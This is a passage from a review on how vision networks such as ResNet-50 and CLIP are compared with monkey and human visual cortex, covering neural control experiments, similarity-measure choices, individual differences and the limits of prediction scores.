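An earlier pilot study, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using recordings from face-selective patches in two monkeys. At many sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. For images altered to produce specific levels of activity, the correlation between intended and measured activity in the first monkey averaged 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second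 monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained network's alterations tended to change the contours of a face, while the standard network's changed textures such as hair and fur. These averages come from only five recording sites per monkey, but the difference between the networks was large in both animals.

The researchers also made images on which the two networks disagreed. Wang (2025) reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that neurons responded as the other network predicted, not the standard one. Images suppressed a neuron when the standard network predicted excitation and the other predicted suppression, and excited it when the predictions were reversed. The features that only the standard network used were apparently less brain-like.

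A model can fail this test because of its fitted weights, even if the network contains the right features. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how. An encoding model predicts a response as

$$
\hat y = w\cdot x
$$

where *x* is the list of an image's features and *w* the list of fitted weights. Prediction depends on this product, but to control the neuron the model must change the image along *w* itself.

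Suppose a neuron's response equals one feature, which has a variance of 100 across natural photographs. A second feature, perhaps a fine texture, has a variance of only 0.01 and doesn't affect the neuron. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but a regression on noisy data gives 1 and 3. The mistake adds 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 to the variance of the prediction error, which is less than 0.1% of the neuron's own variance, so the model still looks almost perfect.

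Now we change an image by one step along the model's weights, which adds 1 to the first feature and 3 to the second. The model predicts that the response will rise by 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, but the response rises by only 1. In a real recording, noise could easily hide such a small change.

This account fits two other results from Wang and colleagues. Networks that failed at control tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons. Some of these networks could still predict which images made by other networks would work. Successful images stay closer to natural photographs, so a wrong weight on an unusual texture has little effect on those predictions.

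These results don't show how training with captions affects control. Wang's list of architectures doesn't mention CLIP or indicate whether any of the ten networks had learned from captions. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a related computer test that did include CLIP. The test fits encoding models to human brain areas selective for faces, places and bodies, then searches for tiny image changes that alter the predicted response. For a model based on CLIP's ResNet-50, an imperceptible change turned a strong predicted response into a very different one. Training with captions therefore didn't prevent this weakness, but whether it helped at all is unknown because the test didn't include the same network trained without captions.

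Prediction is still a reasonable test despite these results, because a network that can't predict responses to photographs is unlikely to control them. The results also show that some networks can control responses. Before these experiments, MIT News described how researchers had used a model of the visual system to design images that drove individual neurons in monkeys to very high activity. Successful control is better evidence about a neuron than a prediction score alone, because it requires finding a change in the image that actually affects the neuron.

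### Choices that change the score

In two cases, the choice of similarity measure mattered as much as the networks did. CLIP's rank on the odd-one-out task depended on whether the researchers used a linear probe, and Höfling and colleagues' conclusion depended on whether they used regression or RSA.

Many researchers subtract each voxel's average response before comparing patterns, and this routine step can change which images count as similar. Suppose two voxels respond to image A with 4 and 4, to image B with 8 and 7, and to image C with 3 and 4. Measured by the angle between patterns, A is closer to B (4 degrees) than to C (8 degrees). Each voxel's average response is 5, so subtracting it turns the patterns into (−1, −1), (3, 2) and (−2, −1). A is now 18 degrees from C and 169 degrees from B. Dujmović and colleagues cite research by Ramírez showing that this step can make clearly different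 matrices look alike, or similar ones look different.

A comparison of distance measures by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that the best measure varied between studies, although it was consistent across brain regions within one study. Brain activity also drifts slowly, so responses recorded close together can look similar for reasons unrelated to the pictures.

A high similarity score can hide a large difference between networks when the regression can combine many units. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limits how many of a network's units a regression may use to predict each neuron. In V1, a random network came close to a label-supervised one only when the regression could combine hundreds of units, so whether the two look similar can depend on the limit researchers choose. The paper also scores the networks separately on natural-looking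 textures and on noise images matched to them in simple statistics, because an overall average can hide a weakness on one type of image.

*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and that nothing within RSA determines which of these mechanisms matters for recognising objects. On this view, choosing between measures that disagree involves a judgement about what the brain is doing.

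Better statistics can deal with some of these problems, such as a result that depends on a lucky choice of photographs. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats both the participants and the images as samples from larger populations, so a difference between two networks has to be large enough to hold for new people and pictures. But the conclusion only extends to pictures from the same population as the originals. If glossy things are usually round in that population, testing more of them won't separate gloss from shape.

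Several measures often agree, which is also reassuring, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they all respond mainly to the same high-variance features, as Lampinen and colleagues warn. Some of the matched comparisons found little or no effect from captions. Those results need as much caution as the positive ones, since either could depend on the measure or the pictures.

### Individual people

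A similarity score usually compares a network with an average across people, and individuals can differ considerably from that average. In Simkova and colleagues' experiment, for example, judgements of pictures and captions agreed far better when averaged over participants than when compared between two individuals.

Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, studied differences between the eight NSD participants, who had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. Each person's arrangement correlated with the responses in their own visual cortex at 0.146 on average. The correlation rose to 0.198 when the measured responses were replaced with predictions from an encoding model fitted to the same person, probably because the predictions contain less noise than the scans.

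Chong and colleagues then compared the eight participants with each other. For each of the 28 pairs, they calculated how similar the two people's judgements, brain responses and encoding models were. Pairs with more similar brain responses tended to have more similar encoding models, but pairs with more similar judgements did not. A model can therefore be specific to one person's brain and still miss how that person's judgements differ from other people's.

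To correct this, the researchers used DreamSim, a network trained on many people's similarity judgements. They kept it fixed and learned one weight for each of the 1,792 numbers in its embedding, separately for each participant. The predicted similarity of images *i* and *j* for person *k* is

$$
S_k(i,j)=\cos(w_k\odot e_i,\;w_k\odot e_j)
$$

where *e* is an image's embedding, *w*ₖ is the person's list of weights and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. If one participant sorts mainly by colour and another by the number of people in the scene, their weights can reflect this. The researchers used the personalised similarities, or DreamSim's general ones, to retrain each participant's encoding model.

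The general similarities brought the models closer to people's judgements but missed the differences between people. The personalised similarities brought the models closest and also captured those differences. This suggests that individual judgements contain real structure that averaging removes. However, eight people are too few to show how much individuals differ in general, and the 28 pairs of people aren't independent because each person appears in seven of them.

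Differences between people also complicate the noise ceiling, because a ceiling based on agreement between participants counts those differences as noise. If brains can do the same hard task with different patterns of activity, as Lampinen and colleagues' networks can, some of the activity counted as noise could be important for how each person does the task. A network could then reach the ceiling without matching any of that activity.

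The participants and pictures are also a narrow sample. Much of the fMRI evidence comes from the eight people in NSD and the three in THINGS. Thousands of photographs per person make each person's results more reliable, but they don't make such small groups representative of everyone.

These collections were built using English captions and nouns, which may also favour networks that learned from English. Chen and colleagues' results make a purely English effect less likely, because CLIP also explained responses in deaf people who named pictures in Chinese Sign Language. However, those pictures showed single objects that are easy to name, and scenes or relations that languages describe differently would be a harder test.

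### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Systems can also behave alike while working differently. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, tested people and a ResNet-50 on whether a picture contained a closed outline among scattered lines. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%. People are thought to follow the line all the way round, but the network's accuracy doesn't show that it does the same.

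But when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance in several tests. They also trained a network that could use only small patches, 33 pixels across, and it still got close to 90% right. It used loose ends on short lines, which usually meant the outline was open. The original network seems to have relied on something else, since the two failed on different pictures. Funke and colleagues do not conclude that the original network had no concept of a closed outline, because a system can have an ability and fail to show it under unfamiliar conditions.

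A low similarity score is inconclusive too. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is the same as in ordinary computation, but the intermediate states look nothing alike. Brains are unlikely to work this way because such computation is slow, but the example shows that similar computation doesn't require similar patterns.

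Some philosophers would say that this is too strict a test for a similarity score. On a view called holism, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, not to things in the world. A network and a brain area with the same pattern of similarities would then, by definition, represent the pictures in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even on this view the match depends on which pictures the researchers use. The match also leaves out what many neuroscientists want to know, such as whether the brain recognises an object by its surface or its shape.

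Höfling and colleagues distinguish between using a network as a tool and using it as a computational model of visual cortex. The usual scores may be enough to choose a tool, for example to predict which photographs will activate a face area. Claiming that the network computes as the brain does requires stronger evidence. They suggest, for example, testing whether it reproduces the pattern of similarities between brain regions as well as matching each region separately.

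A high score on new pictures therefore supports the conclusion that the network's embeddings contain information that predicts human responses to pictures of that kind. If the measure is RSA, it also suggests that many of the same pictures have similar representations in the network and the person. For CLIP, this means that an image encoder trained with captions can learn some of the same distinctions as high-level visual cortex. The score doesn't show whether the cortex bases those distinctions on the same features, computes them in the same way or learned any of them through language.
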